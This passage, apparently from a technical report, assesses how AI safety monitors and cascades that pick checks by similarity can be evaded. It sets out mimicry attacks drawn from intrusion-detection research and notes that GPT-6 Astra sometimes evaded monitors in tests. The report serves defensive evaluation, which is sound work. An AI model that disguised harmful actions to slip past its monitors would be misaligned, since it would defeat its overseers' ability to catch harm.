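*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a guardrail for AI agents, is the published system closest to selection by similarity. It stores checks as written instructions, such as confirming that no file already exists at the destination before the agent moves a file there. When the agent proposes an action, a language model rewrites it both in plain English and as a tool command. The guardrail uses the two versions together as a key to find the checks it stored for similar actions.

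Two more language-model roles then work on the list. The Analyzer revises the retrieved checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. The Executor carries out each check by reasoning or calling a tool, and deletes any that it classifies as redundant, incorrect or likely to block legitimate actions. The system then saves the updated list in memory for the next similar action.

AGrail never skips the guardrail, because the Analyzer and the Executor both run on every action. An inventory would still list three points where it can check less. First, the final list may lack the relevant check because memory did not return it and the Analyzer did not add it. Second, the Executor may delete the check. Third, the Executor may rely on reasoning for a question that a tool could have settled. Deletion probably deserves the most attention, since it also affects similar actions later.

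AGrail only partly estimates local competence. It looks for similar cases, but its memory mainly holds actions, safety categories and checks. Its evidence that a check is useless for some kind of action is the Executor's judgement, whereas a selector of the kind described in the previous section would use verified outcomes. An attacker might also be able to poison the stored judgements.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, AGrail stopped every prompt injection in two test sets and blocked 4.4% of harmless operating-system actions. Attacks that hid malicious elements in web pages still succeeded 17% of the time on average. All these attacks targeted the agent, so the results give little indication of how well retrieval would work against an attacker who shaped an action to match the wrong memories.

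### Cascades that stop at a low score

Anthropic's production system is a cascade whose first check takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues score every exchange with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and was the only check on the rest. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

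The probe estimates harm, but no part of the system estimates how reliable the probe is on exchanges like the current one. In their earlier two-classifier cascade, however, Cunningham and colleagues set the escalation threshold so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This partly answers the objection, because the threshold then depends on the catch rate for harmful inputs, which barely affects local accuracy when harm is rare. But that rate is calculated over all known attacks together, so a particular kind of disguise could evade the first classifier much more often than average.

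The probe's score also counts after escalation. The production system combines the two scores (on a logarithmic scale of odds) like this:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system flagged anything above zero, and an exchange barely qualified for escalation with a probe score of −2. The classifier's score would have to exceed 2.4 for the system to flag the exchange. An attacker who lowers the probe's score makes escalation less likely and raises the classifier score needed to flag an exchange that is escalated.

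Even so, combining the scores seems to help the defender on balance. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe agreed less closely with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores with those of the Haiku-based classifier, fewer attacks got through than with either alone. A disguise that works on one is less likely to work on the other, at least for attacks nobody designed to beat both.

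Red-teaming of the whole system showed no sign that the cascade weakened it. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. An earlier Anthropic system, which ran its compute-heavy classifier on every exchange, had two such vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. These counts are too small to rank the two systems, which also differ in more than whether they use a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues add that expert testers outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, meaning jailbreaks that work on most harmful questions in a domain.

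*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks by applying two thresholds to a probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if it is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best version sent it about 8% of prompts. This version had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

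This cascade looks more like a competence estimate because its middle band sends uncertain cases to the better-informed judge. But the band relies on the probe's own certainty, and the probe can confidently give a disguised attack a low score. Both thresholds belong in the inventory, but the lower one matters more because a mistake there lets an attack through, while a mistake at the upper one blocks a legitimate user.

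An evaluator should also ask which errors the thresholds were meant to minimise. Google DeepMind's researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. This weighting is defensible when almost all traffic is harmless. However, their tuning data contained only short, direct attacks, while the test data also had jailbreaks, long prompts and conversations that became malicious over several turns. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 26.3% of the multi-turn ones. Those figures are for the probe with a single threshold. For the cascade, the evaluator needs the share of attacks that score below the lower threshold, because the cascade does not check those again.

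### A topic filter and several coverage rules

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. In the first tier, fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns one of those subjects. If any of them flags it, a specially trained reasoning model classifies the response by threat category, if any applies, and blocks high-risk responses. Some of the first-tier classifiers take the model's activations as input, while others are updated versions of classifiers OpenAI used with earlier models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists newer cards, including one for GPT-6 Cyber, so an evaluator should check whether the design has changed.

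The first tier predicts a question's topic rather than estimating competence. The reasoning model therefore runs on harmless biology questions as well as harmful ones, which takes more compute than filtering for harm but makes the system less likely to miss a harmful question. An attacker who makes a dangerous biology question sound innocent must also disguise its topic to avoid the reasoning model. Letting any single classifier escalate a question also helps, because the attacker has to get past all of them.

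Topic filters are still vulnerable to coded language. Cunningham and colleagues found that such language could get past an earlier classifier that read only the model's output. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the output together with the request, and high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

The card also describes decisions that don't involve a score. A second system reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment, meaning that the agent is acting outside what the user intended, and can pause a conversation. OpenAI does not apply this system to Astra in the Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface, the Responses API, OpenAI applies it to certain requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, but the system can't connect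 those requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. These coverage rules are fixed, and the developer who calls the model chooses the interface.

OpenAI gives a sensible reason for the exemption, and an inventory should record such reasons because they can stop being true. If a later version of the interface allowed reasoning and tool use together, the exemption would need a new justification. The inventory should also record when each check runs. The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes.

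Account history can also affect which checks run. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and sometimes manual review, and vetted users can get a more permissive configuration. An unflagged account is therefore "easy" in one respect, although it still goes through the misuse monitor. A new account has no history to flag, so an evaluator should check whether the system treats it like an account with a good history.

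### The inventory, filled in

The table applies the four questions to these systems. Its second column gives what each selector predicts, which shows whether it estimates competence.

| Selector | What it predicts | Features | Who can influence them | What runs if "easy" | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, Lee and colleagues | Whether only the large guard is right (competence) | Small guard's final-layer state | Whoever writes the prompt or response | Small guard | 19.7% of examples go to the large guard |
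| Memory, Luo and colleagues | Which stored checks suit similar actions (partly competence) | The action in plain English and as a command | The agent, and anyone whose text it follows | The edited list of checks | 4.4% of harmless operating-system actions blocked |
| Probe, Cunningham and colleagues | Harm | Activations of the model that is answering | The user, through the conversation | Probe alone | 5.5% of traffic escalated |
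| Probe, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Harm, with a band for uncertain cases | Activations on the prompt | The user, through the prompt | Probe alone | About 8% of cases go to a language model |
| Misuse monitor, OpenAI | Topic | Several topic classifiers, some reading activations | The user, through the conversation | Model's own refusals and account-level review | Any one flag escalates |
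| Misalignment monitor, OpenAI | Nothing (fixed rule) | Interface | The developer who calls the model | Misuse monitor | Chat Completions exempt for Astra |

Only the router and, in part, the memory have the weakness described in the previous section, where an accurate record leads to the wrong choice. The two probe cascades have a related weakness, because the attacker has to get a low score from a check that uses little compute. How exposed each component is depends heavily on its entry in the fourth column.

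### Features an attacker can and can't shape

Wording and stated purpose are the easiest features for an attacker to manipulate. Whoever writes the input controls its titles, descriptions, comments and claims of approval, and can usually change them without affecting the harm. A selector that relies on them therefore lets the attacker influence how closely the input is checked. The same problem applies to an agent's written reasoning if the model itself may be the attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

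Structural features, such as which files a change touches or which tool an action calls, are somewhat harder to fake. Changing the title doesn't affect them, but the attacker can still choose an attack that fits an easy category, as the altered install command does.

Internal activations are even harder for an attacker to manipulate, mainly because an outsider can neither read them nor set them directly. But they still depend on the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports results for both a probe that reads activations and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks. When the attacks used ready-made jailbreaks, which alter a prompt mechanically, for instance by adding a suffix, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

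The order reversed when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, with the probe missing 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missing 20.7%. The researchers used another model to confirm that the answers were still harmful. Activations seem to be less affected by superficial changes to the wording than by changes to what the whole prompt appears to be about, and imitating easy inputs is the second kind of change. This result covers only one probe in one domain, but it is a good reason not to assume that attackers can't manipulate activations.

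How a selector summarises its features can matter as much as where those features come from. A simple probe that averaged its score over every token missed 99.1% of attacks in prompts padded with whole code repositories, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe takes the highest score among short stretches of text and missed 3.0% of the same attacks, even though it was trained without long prompts. Anyone who can add text to an input can influence an average, so an evaluator should look for averages in the selector's code.

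Permissions are a better feature if the environment enforces them. An action that needs to reach an outside server must have network access, however it is described. Permissions stop being useful when the agent already has broad access, because it has nothing new to request. They can also miss access that happens later. The harmful documentation edit needs no unusual permission when the agent proposes it, because the network access happens only when someone follows the instructions.

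An action's effects are the hardest feature to disguise, because they usually are the harm. Luo and colleagues built some of their tests around actions that look harmless in isolation, such as renaming a file, but destroy data because of what is already on the machine. A tool can detect this danger by inspecting the disk, even though the action's wording gives no sign of it. With such tools available, AGrail let through at most 5% of these attacks and of direct sabotage attempts. For the documentation edit, the equivalent check would run the install command in an isolated environment and record which servers it contacts. This takes more work than reading a title, and it can miss effects that appear only later or only on certain machines.

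A feature that is hard to disguise won't protect a selector that gives it too little weight. Suppose the documentation selector compares changes on twenty features, each scored 0 if it matches and 1 if it differs, and one feature records whether an install command contacts an unfamiliar server. The harmful edit matches a typical documentation edit on the other nineteen, so the distance between them is 1. Two harmless documentation edits might easily differ in three or four features, such as author, size and time of day. The selector would therefore still find the same twenty harmless neighbours, even though it recorded the unfamiliar server.

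## What intrusion detection shows about imitating normal behaviour

Since the early 2000s, security researchers have been studying detectors that have the same problem as the documentation selector. Many intrusion detectors learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it does something unfamiliar. If they record the wrong features, an attacker can do harm while the recorded features still look normal. Research on these attacks and the repairs to them shows fairly precisely what such an attacker needs, and someone attacking a selector needs most of the same things.

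### Learning what a program normally does

Programs act on the rest of a computer through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, found that a program makes these calls in much the same short sequences whenever it works normally. Their detector slides a window along a record of normal use and stores each pair of calls within it, with their order and distance apart. It then slides the same window along new activity and counts the pairs it hasn't stored.

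The paper's example uses eight calls and a window that looks three calls ahead, which gives 18 pairs. Changing one call in the middle produces four unfamiliar pairs, a mismatch rate of 22%. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but added only about 1,500 distinct pairs to the store. Other common programs were easy to distinguish from sendmail, with mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against its store.

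A small store of normal patterns matters because a detector can't find anything abnormal if every possible pattern counts as normal. Forrest and colleagues also deliberately made their detector ignore timing and the arguments of each system call, such as the name of the file to open. They wanted to see how well a simple description would work, and accepted that some intrusions might show up only in the information they had left out.

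### An attacker who knows the detector

Wagner and Soto worked out how an attacker could use those omissions. Their attacker knows the algorithm, can study similar machines, and needs only a partial list of the accepted patterns in the store, such as those that several of those machines share.

They also assumed that the attacker can take over the program without being detected. A typical break-in makes the program run the attacker's instructions without adding any system calls, so the detector records nothing unusual until those instructions start doing harm.

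A patient attacker could wait for a moment when the harmful calls would fit the detector's stored patterns. Wagner and Soto thought this only somewhat dangerous, since that moment might never come. A better method for the attacker is to stop running the real program and imitate its calls, inserting the harmful ones where they fit. The imitated sequence doesn't have to be one the real program could produce, because the detector compares it only with the stored patterns.

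The detectors of the time made such imitation easy. They recorded each system call a program made but not whether it succeeded, so an attacker could pad an attack with calls that failed. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as padding, with exceptions such as the one that ends the program. Because the detectors ignored arguments, opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. An attacker can also often reorder the harmful calls or replace one with another that has the same effect.

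### An overlap between two sets

Wagner and Soto reduced all this to a question about two sets. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, including padded and rearranged versions. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

The detector they analysed judges each call by the five calls before it, so a finite-state machine, a model that moves between a limited number of states, can describe A exactly, and another can describe M. A standard algorithm then either finds a sequence in both sets or proves that none exists. Their program took less than a second, and a defender could run it as easily as an attacker.

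They tried it on pH, the only working detector of this kind whose source code they could obtain. pH descends from the 1996 detector and also slows a program down, doubling the delay for every mismatch among the last 128 calls. They trained it on a file-transfer server, wuftpd, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then picked an existing attack script more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

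The harmful part of the script made 15 system calls. Nine of them repeated the same change of directory, so one call could replace them, leaving seven. The search proved that no amount of padding would get those seven past pH, because three of them, including the one that starts an interactive shell, would cause a mismatch with the stored behaviour wherever they were placed.

Wagner and Soto then changed the attacker's goal to adding an administrator account to the password file, which might serve an attacker just as well as getting a shell. That took eight calls, none of them among the forbidden three. This time the search found a sequence of 135 calls, made up of the eight harmful ones and 127 used as padding. The sequence caused no mismatches, although pH tolerates a few. A stricter detector related to pH, using the same stored behaviour, also accepted it. Finding the sequence took a few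 hours once the software was ready.

An evaluator who stopped after the first search would have called pH secure against this script. The proof was correct, but it covered only the versions of the attack that Wagner and Soto put into M. Evaluators of AI monitors could easily make the same mistake by rewording one harmful request many times without asking what else would satisfy the attacker.

Wagner and Soto acknowledge the limits of their test. They did not build the sequence into a working exploit or measure how well an attacker could predict the store on a real target, and they studied only one script, one program, one configuration and one detector. However, the narrow training data probably made their task harder, because a detector trained on more kinds of normal use accepts more sequences.

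### Recording more, and forging more

In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) reached a similar result by a different method in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. They started from what the detector could not represent. A detector that compares six calls at a time misses a sequence that becomes unfamiliar only over seven, so they reshaped common attacks into such sequences.

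Defenders responded by recording more about each call. A detector could record where the program was in its code when it made the call, or the return addresses, which show the chain of functions that led there. It could also keep a longer history. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) compared the options on four server programs. For each combination, Gao and colleagues searched exhaustively for the shortest disguised version of an attack that adds an administrator account.

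On one version of the Apache web server, an attacker needed at least 28 calls to get past a detector that checked return addresses and kept a history of one step. No disguised attack got past the detector when it kept a history of two steps. Checking return addresses made a large test job take about 6% longer, and Gao and colleagues recommended that detectors always check them. But they assumed that the training data covered all normal behaviour, so their comparison leaves out the false alarms that a stricter detector might raise.

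They also showed that an attacker can forge return addresses, which earlier work had largely ruled out. The forgery takes up space, and some break-ins give the attacker only a small area of memory, so certain attacks no longer fit. As a further defence, they suggested shuffling the program's layout so that nobody outside can know the right addresses in advance, although attack code running inside the program may be able to read them.

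By 2005, a tool could do this work for attackers. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, describes a tool that analyses a program and finds ways for an attacker to regain control after each system call. The attacker can then make every call from the right place in the code, and needs only an ordinary mimicry attack. The researchers used the tool to exploit three vulnerable programs without detection, and analysed three real applications to check that the technique applied more widely. *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, by Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, responds with a defence based on a map of the paths that execution can take through the program.

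Some network intrusion detectors learn how often each byte value normally appears and flag traffic with unusual frequencies. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues evaded such detectors by adjusting attack traffic until its byte statistics matched the normal profile. Fogla and Lee's follow-up, *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the best possible match is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but standard solvers could still find near-optimal matches. An attacker only needs a match good enough for the detector's threshold. Similarly, a weak check's estimated competence only has to be high enough for a selector to choose it.

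More recent detectors use provenance graphs, which link processes, files and network connections to show which affected which. A graph holds far more context than a run of six calls. Even so, Goyal, Han and colleagues found in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023) that mimicry still worked because of design choices that many of these detectors share. They also return to an old question in the field, whether malicious acts differ inherently from regular activity. One reply is *MirGuard* (2025), a provenance detector meant to withstand attackers who manipulate the graph.

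Over these two decades, richer features usually made an attack longer or harder to construct, and sometimes ruled it out for a particular program and goal, but not in general. The same is probably true of a selector that moves from titles to file paths to activations. An evaluator should credit each move for the disguises it blocks, but still has to test it against someone who knows about the new feature.

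### Modelling the arguments, and using several models

Some defenders turned from refining the sequence of system calls to checking the calls' arguments, which the sequence leaves out. *Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes models that learn what normal arguments look like for each program and each kind of call. One model learns the usual length of a text argument, another the distribution of its characters, and a third its structure. A fourth learns the normal values of arguments that take only a few, such as the user accounts a program switches to.

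Mutz and colleagues' detector found all 25 relevant attacks in a standard set of test data and raised 39 false alarms. On the same data, a detector based on call sequences missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms, and one that compared activity with its nearest neighbours missed two and raised 179. These attacks were not disguised, and Mutz and colleagues had chosen their features after studying known attacks, so the comparison favours their detector somewhat. They also ran it for five days on their own mail server, where it raised 15 false alarms in about 496,000 calls.

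Padding an attack with harmless calls doesn't help against this detector, because it examines each call's arguments separately. Mutz and colleagues ran a script that attacks wuftpd, and the detector flagged 86 of its calls. They argue that it would still flag all 86 if the attacker padded the sequence, though they did not test a padded version. They acknowledge that an attacker might also imitate normal arguments. But an attacker who faces both kinds of detector has to find one version of the attack that evades both.

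The system gives its character-distribution model less weight when an argument is short, because very short text gives an unreliable distribution. A Bayesian network makes this adjustment and calculates the probability of an attack from the models' scores and how those scores depend on each other. The network produced about half as many false alarms as adding up the scores when both methods were set to catch every attack. The adjustment is a simple estimate of local competence, meaning how well a model handles inputs like the present one. Unlike a selector, it never stops a model from running, so an attacker who shortens an argument can weaken one model's influence, but the other three still examine the call.

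### The break-in can give the attack away

Wagner and Soto assumed that the break-in itself would go undetected, which turned out to favour the attacker. Before gaining control, an attacker has to get the program into a vulnerable state, often by sending it malformed commands. The program responds with system calls that the attacker can't freely choose. Most of the calls that Mutz and colleagues flagged in the wuftpd script came from this phase, when the script repeatedly probed the server for settings that would work.

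Later experiments on four vulnerable Unix programs measured the break-in separately from the later phase of the attack. Disguising the later phase worked well. For a backup program called restore, the mismatch rate in that phase fell to 0.4%, but the rate over the whole attack was still 46%. Even if the later phase had caused no mismatches, the break-ins alone would have produced rates of about 3% to 25% across the four programs.

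An attacker can lower such a percentage by adding more harmless calls at the end. The same dilution defeats a probe that averages over a long prompt. It doesn't work against pH, which counts mismatches among recent calls and reacts before the attack is over. At the settings in these experiments, 30 mismatches among the last 128 calls would delay the next call by about four months, stalling the attack before its disguised part could run.

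How much the break-in reveals depends on the vulnerability. In an undisguised attack on the network tool traceroute, the break-in caused only 8% of the mismatches. A defender therefore can't rely on the break-in to reveal an attack, but ignoring it makes mimicry look easier than it often is.

### What resistance to mimicry costs

Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argue in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that the field had become too concerned with mimicry. A detector that records more features needs more training to learn what is normal, and raises more false alarms in the meantime. Some researchers avoided both problems by deriving the accepted behaviour from the program's code. Such a detector accepts everything the code can do, so it raises almost no false alarms, but it can't detect an attack that uses only code already in the program.

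Many attacks don't need to imitate normal behaviour. In one that Forrest and colleagues had tested, the attacker confused sendmail about where to deliver a message, so sendmail fell back on a default file. The attacker had already replaced that file with a link to another file on the system, which sendmail then overwrote. The attacker injected no code. According to Inoue and Somayaji, only one of the attacks in the 1996 tests could reasonably have used mimicry.

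Somayaji helped create both the 1996 detector and pH, so he had a stake in defending them. But the trade-off is real, and false alarms may well have done more than mimicry to keep these detectors out of use. *ORTHRUS* (2025) reports that industry is still reluctant to adopt provenance detectors, despite their nearly perfect published accuracy.

Inoue and Somayaji recommend combining several simple profiles, each based on a different kind of observation and tuned to raise few false alarms. Each profile alone would miss more attacks, including disguised ones, but an attack that fits one profile may not fit another. Disagreement between the profiles can also serve as a warning.

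In AI monitoring, a close equivalent of the sendmail attack is an agent's honest mistake that happens to look routine. Making imitation harder doesn't help in such cases. A defender should find out how many harmful inputs already look easy before devoting many resources to those an attacker might alter to look that way.

### When mimicry succeeds, and whether a selector is exposed

To imitate normal behaviour, an attacker must first know some of what the system accepts. An attacker can often guess which categories a selector treats as easy, but its exact features and thresholds are harder to guess, especially if it uses a model's activations. Keeping these details secret is still weak protection, because an attacker who sees which edits go through quickly can build a partial list of what the selector treats as easy by trial and error.

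The disguised attack must also still do its harm. System calls make this unusually easy for the attacker, because the operating system defines precisely what each call does and a failed call does nothing. The losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured suggest that a disguised attack in text is not guaranteed to stay as harmful, although the altered install command is closer to the system-call case.

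Even a skilled mimic fails if nothing harmful fits within the accepted behaviour. The wuftpd store was narrow enough to exclude a shell but not a change to the password file. "Documentation" is a broad category because it includes commands that people will copy and run. If the selector treated only spelling corrections outside commands and links as easy, the attacker would have to do harm through a spelling correction. That would still be possible, for example by changing "never" to "always" in a safety instruction, but such attacks are fewer and suit fewer goals. The restriction helps more against an attacker who needs one particular package server in one particular file than against one who would accept any foothold in the company, because the first has far fewer options.

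Attackers differ most in whether they have to break in. An outside contributor who submits a documentation edit uses a channel that the company provides, so there is no break-in to detect. A misaligned model doesn't have to break in either, because it already has the agent's position and permissions. A third party who plants instructions in a web page does have to break in, by getting the agent to find the page, read it and change what it was doing. Each step may leave a trace in the agent's record, but a selector that examines only the final action ignores those traces. An evaluator should therefore check whether the selector's features include the agent's recent history, and whether an unusual event earlier in the session still affects the selector's choice when the agent takes the harmful action.

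Finally, the attacker needs room for the disguise. Forged return addresses sometimes made an attack too large for the available memory, and 127 of the 135 calls in Wagner and Soto's sequence were padding. An attacker can easily surround one bad line with ordinary text in a long readme, but has very little room to do so in a single short command. Limits on input length make some disguises impractical, though they wouldn't stop the documentation edit, which needs hardly any padding.

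### Looking easy is only half the task

The analogy is imperfect because a sequence that looks normal to pH faces no further check, while an input that looks easy to a selector still has to get past the weak check. Some machine-learning intrusion detectors do select their defences, but the detectors described above ran the same models on everything, so their history is not evidence of how often an attacker would manage both to look easy and to get past the weak check.

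Wagner and Soto's two sets need only a small extension to describe the difference. Let E be the inputs that the selector judges easy, W those that the weak check would pass, and S those that the strong check would pass. If easy inputs go to the weak check alone and all others go to the strong check alone, the monitor accepts:

(E ∩ W) ∪ (S outside E)

An attacker who imitates easy inputs needs a harmful input that the selector judges easy and the classifier passes (one in E ∩ W). Suppose an attacker could write the harmful documentation edit in 1,000 ways, and the reviewer would pass ten of them. The selector judges 200 of the 1,000 easy, and the classifier passes 60 of those. The reviewer examines the other 800 and passes eight. The monitor therefore accepts 68 versions, compared with ten if the reviewer examined everything. But if the classifier caught all 200 easy-looking versions, the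 monitor would accept only the eight, and an attacker who imitated easy inputs would do worse than one who didn't.

The amount of protection therefore depends on how much E and W overlap. In a cascade where a low score from the weak check counts as a pass, E lies inside W, the second step disappears, and the analogy with pH is exact. The documentation selector is an intermediate case, because its classifier may still detect something that the selector does not examine. A weak check that compares install commands with a list of approved servers would be much less affected by the disguise. It would serve the same purpose as the argument models of Mutz and colleagues, which do not examine the sequence that the attacker imitates.

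In another respect, the selector is easier to fool than the old detectors. Forrest and colleagues' method treats anything absent from its store as suspicious, but a nearest-neighbour selector always finds its k neighbours, however distant, unless it has a maximum distance. An attacker therefore only needs an input that is closer to harmless past inputs than to harmful ones, and it doesn't have to match any of them exactly. If the record contains no harmful documentation edits, almost any edit that even loosely resembles documentation will fool the selector.

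Evaluators of neural networks also cannot prove that a given attack has no disguise. Wagner and Soto could prove this by search for pH, because a finite-state machine could describe everything that pH accepted. Nobody has a comparable way to list the inputs that a neural network will judge easy. An evaluator can search for successful disguises and report how many attempts failed, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof. Changing the attacker's goal was enough to get around even Wagner and Soto's proof.

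The defender has one clear advantage over the builders of anomaly detectors, because becoming stricter causes fewer extra false alarms. A stricter detector raises a false alarm for every additional harmless sequence it rejects, whereas a stricter selector sends the additional inputs to the strong check, which can still pass them. Suppose the company narrows its definition of an easy edit, and 810 more harmless changes a month go to the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to deal with about eight extra false alarms, compared with 810 if an anomaly detector had rejected the same changes. The company also has to pay for the 810 extra reviews and wait for them to finish.

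## Published evidence on selectors under attack

Wagner and Soto tested mimicry against a working detector. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for a selector that chooses checks by local competence. Such a test would disguise harmful inputs until their nearest neighbours in the record were cases that a weak check had handled well, and count how often the weak check ran alone and missed the harm.

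Researchers have come close to studying this kind of attack in two ways. Some have attacked the classifiers that a selector chooses from, but not the selector. Others have attacked the selector itself, usually one that decides which language model answers a question.

Selection can look like a defence when attacks target the classifiers. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023), for instance, proposes selection as protection against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the models' parameters. This is sensible because a good selector can avoid classifiers that an attack has made unreliable. But these attacks don't test whether the selector would still choose well if someone tried to mislead it.

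### Choosing a defence for each network record

Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a selector for intrusion detectors that classify records of network traffic. For each record, the selector picks one of ten defences against manipulation, because no single defence did best against every attack. Some of the defences learn from manipulated examples, and others add noise to a record or simplify it before classifying it.

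To train their selector, Chen and colleagues manipulated traffic records with nine published attacks and ran all ten defences on the results. They labelled each record with the defence that did best, and the selector learned to predict that label from the record's features. It takes about a millisecond per record, compared with 23 to 27 milliseconds for trying every defence.

They compared it with an oracle, with the fixed defence that had done best in training, and with a nearest-neighbour selector. The nearest-neighbour selector uses the defence that suited the most similar training data. It measures similarity by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two records' features. The table gives F1 scores on four public traffic datasets, averaged over the nine attacks.

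| Traffic data | Oracle | SAGE | Nearest-neighbour selector | Best fixed defence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 93.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 64.2 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 83.3 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 43.3 |
| X-IIoTID | 95.9 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 59.8 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 86.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 69.2 |

SAGE beat the best fixed defence on all four collections, by 2 to 9 points. Looking up similar records achieved three-fifths to four-fifths of that gain, so selection by similarity works when nobody is trying to mislead it.

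The paper's headline figures are more impressive than this table. The 3.8-point gap to the oracle is for Edge-IIoTset, while the gap on WUSTL-IIoT is 21.9 points. The reported 201% improvement over the best fixed defence comes from WUSTL-IIoT, where SAGE's average score was only 1.9 points higher. The 201% is an average of percentage gains, and almost all of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, against which the fixed defence scored 2.1 and SAGE scored 40.5. The fixed defence did better than SAGE against five of the other eight attacks.

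The scoring could also hide missed intrusions. Each score averages the chosen defences' F1 scores, weighted by how many records each defence received, so a defence that received few records and missed every intrusion among them would barely lower the score.

How close a selector comes to its oracle also depends on how the oracle is defined. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the system, with nine defences and six attacks, came within 1.7 points of its oracle on UNSW-NB15. That oracle chose one defence for a whole dataset, while SAGE's oracle chooses one for each record. Against an attack that both papers used, the oracle scored 81.8 in *DYNAMITE* and 95.1 in SAGE. The extra defence may account for some of the increase, but choosing a defence for each record probably accounts for most of it.

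### What the attacks on SAGE tested

Chen and colleagues report nine attacks, which change a record so that a classifier mislabels it. The selector has to work with the altered record, but none of the attacks is designed to influence the selector's choice.

The test data also resembled the training data unusually closely. Chen and colleagues applied every attack to the same held-out records at four strengths. They trained the selector on the versions with strength 0.1 and tested it on those with strengths 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3. They describe no further split by record, so each test record seems to have also been in the training data, attacked at a different strength. A nearest-neighbour selector could often have found the training version of the same record. DYNAMITE used the same kind of split.

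In a harder test, Chen and colleagues withheld three of the nine attacks from the selector's training. Average scores fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points, which they present as evidence of stability, but scores against some of the withheld attacks fell much further. On Edge-IIoTset, the score against an attack called CaFA fell from 70.5 to 31.1, and on WUSTL-IIoT, the score against DeepFool fell from 36.2 to 1.0. A defender should plan for the lower figures, because an attacker can keep using an attack the selector has never seen.

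### Seven neighbours and a similarity weight

InfoLab-SKKU's *VisionDES* (accepted at KDD 2026) works more like the selector in the documentation example. It uses the DINO encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, then finds the seven nearest images in a labelled collection. It scores each classifier by its results on those seven images, and the KNORA rules are among the options.

VisionDES also gives each classifier a second score, for similarity. It compares the classifier's internal representation of the new image with its average representation of the seven neighbours, and combines the two scores:

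weight = α × local competence + (1 − α) × similarity

The value of α changes from image to image, depending on which score separates the classifiers better.

VisionDES, using six classifiers, correctly classified 81.3% of unaltered ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 51.7% when the attack targeted five of the six classifiers. Under the same attack, three methods that combine all six classifiers scored 26.2% to 37.1%, and a rival dynamic method scored 39.5%. In one illustrated case, an attacked classifier's similarity score fell from 0.847 to 0.062, so its vote counted for much less.

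InfoLab-SKKU describes attacks on the classifiers but none on the encoder that finds the neighbours. It measured how far altered images moved in DINO's representation and found that they hardly moved, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). However, other networks had generated those alterations, so the measurement gives little idea of what an attacker could do by trying to move an image into a different neighbourhood.

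The similarity score also depends on a disagreement between the encoder and the attacked classifier, which a mimic would avoid. In these tests, the encoder still finds images that really are similar to the new one, but the attacked classifier's representation of the new image no longer matches its representations of those images. A disguised documentation edit would look like ordinary documentation to both the encoder and the weak check, so the weak check's representation of the edit would match those of its neighbours and the similarity score would stay high.

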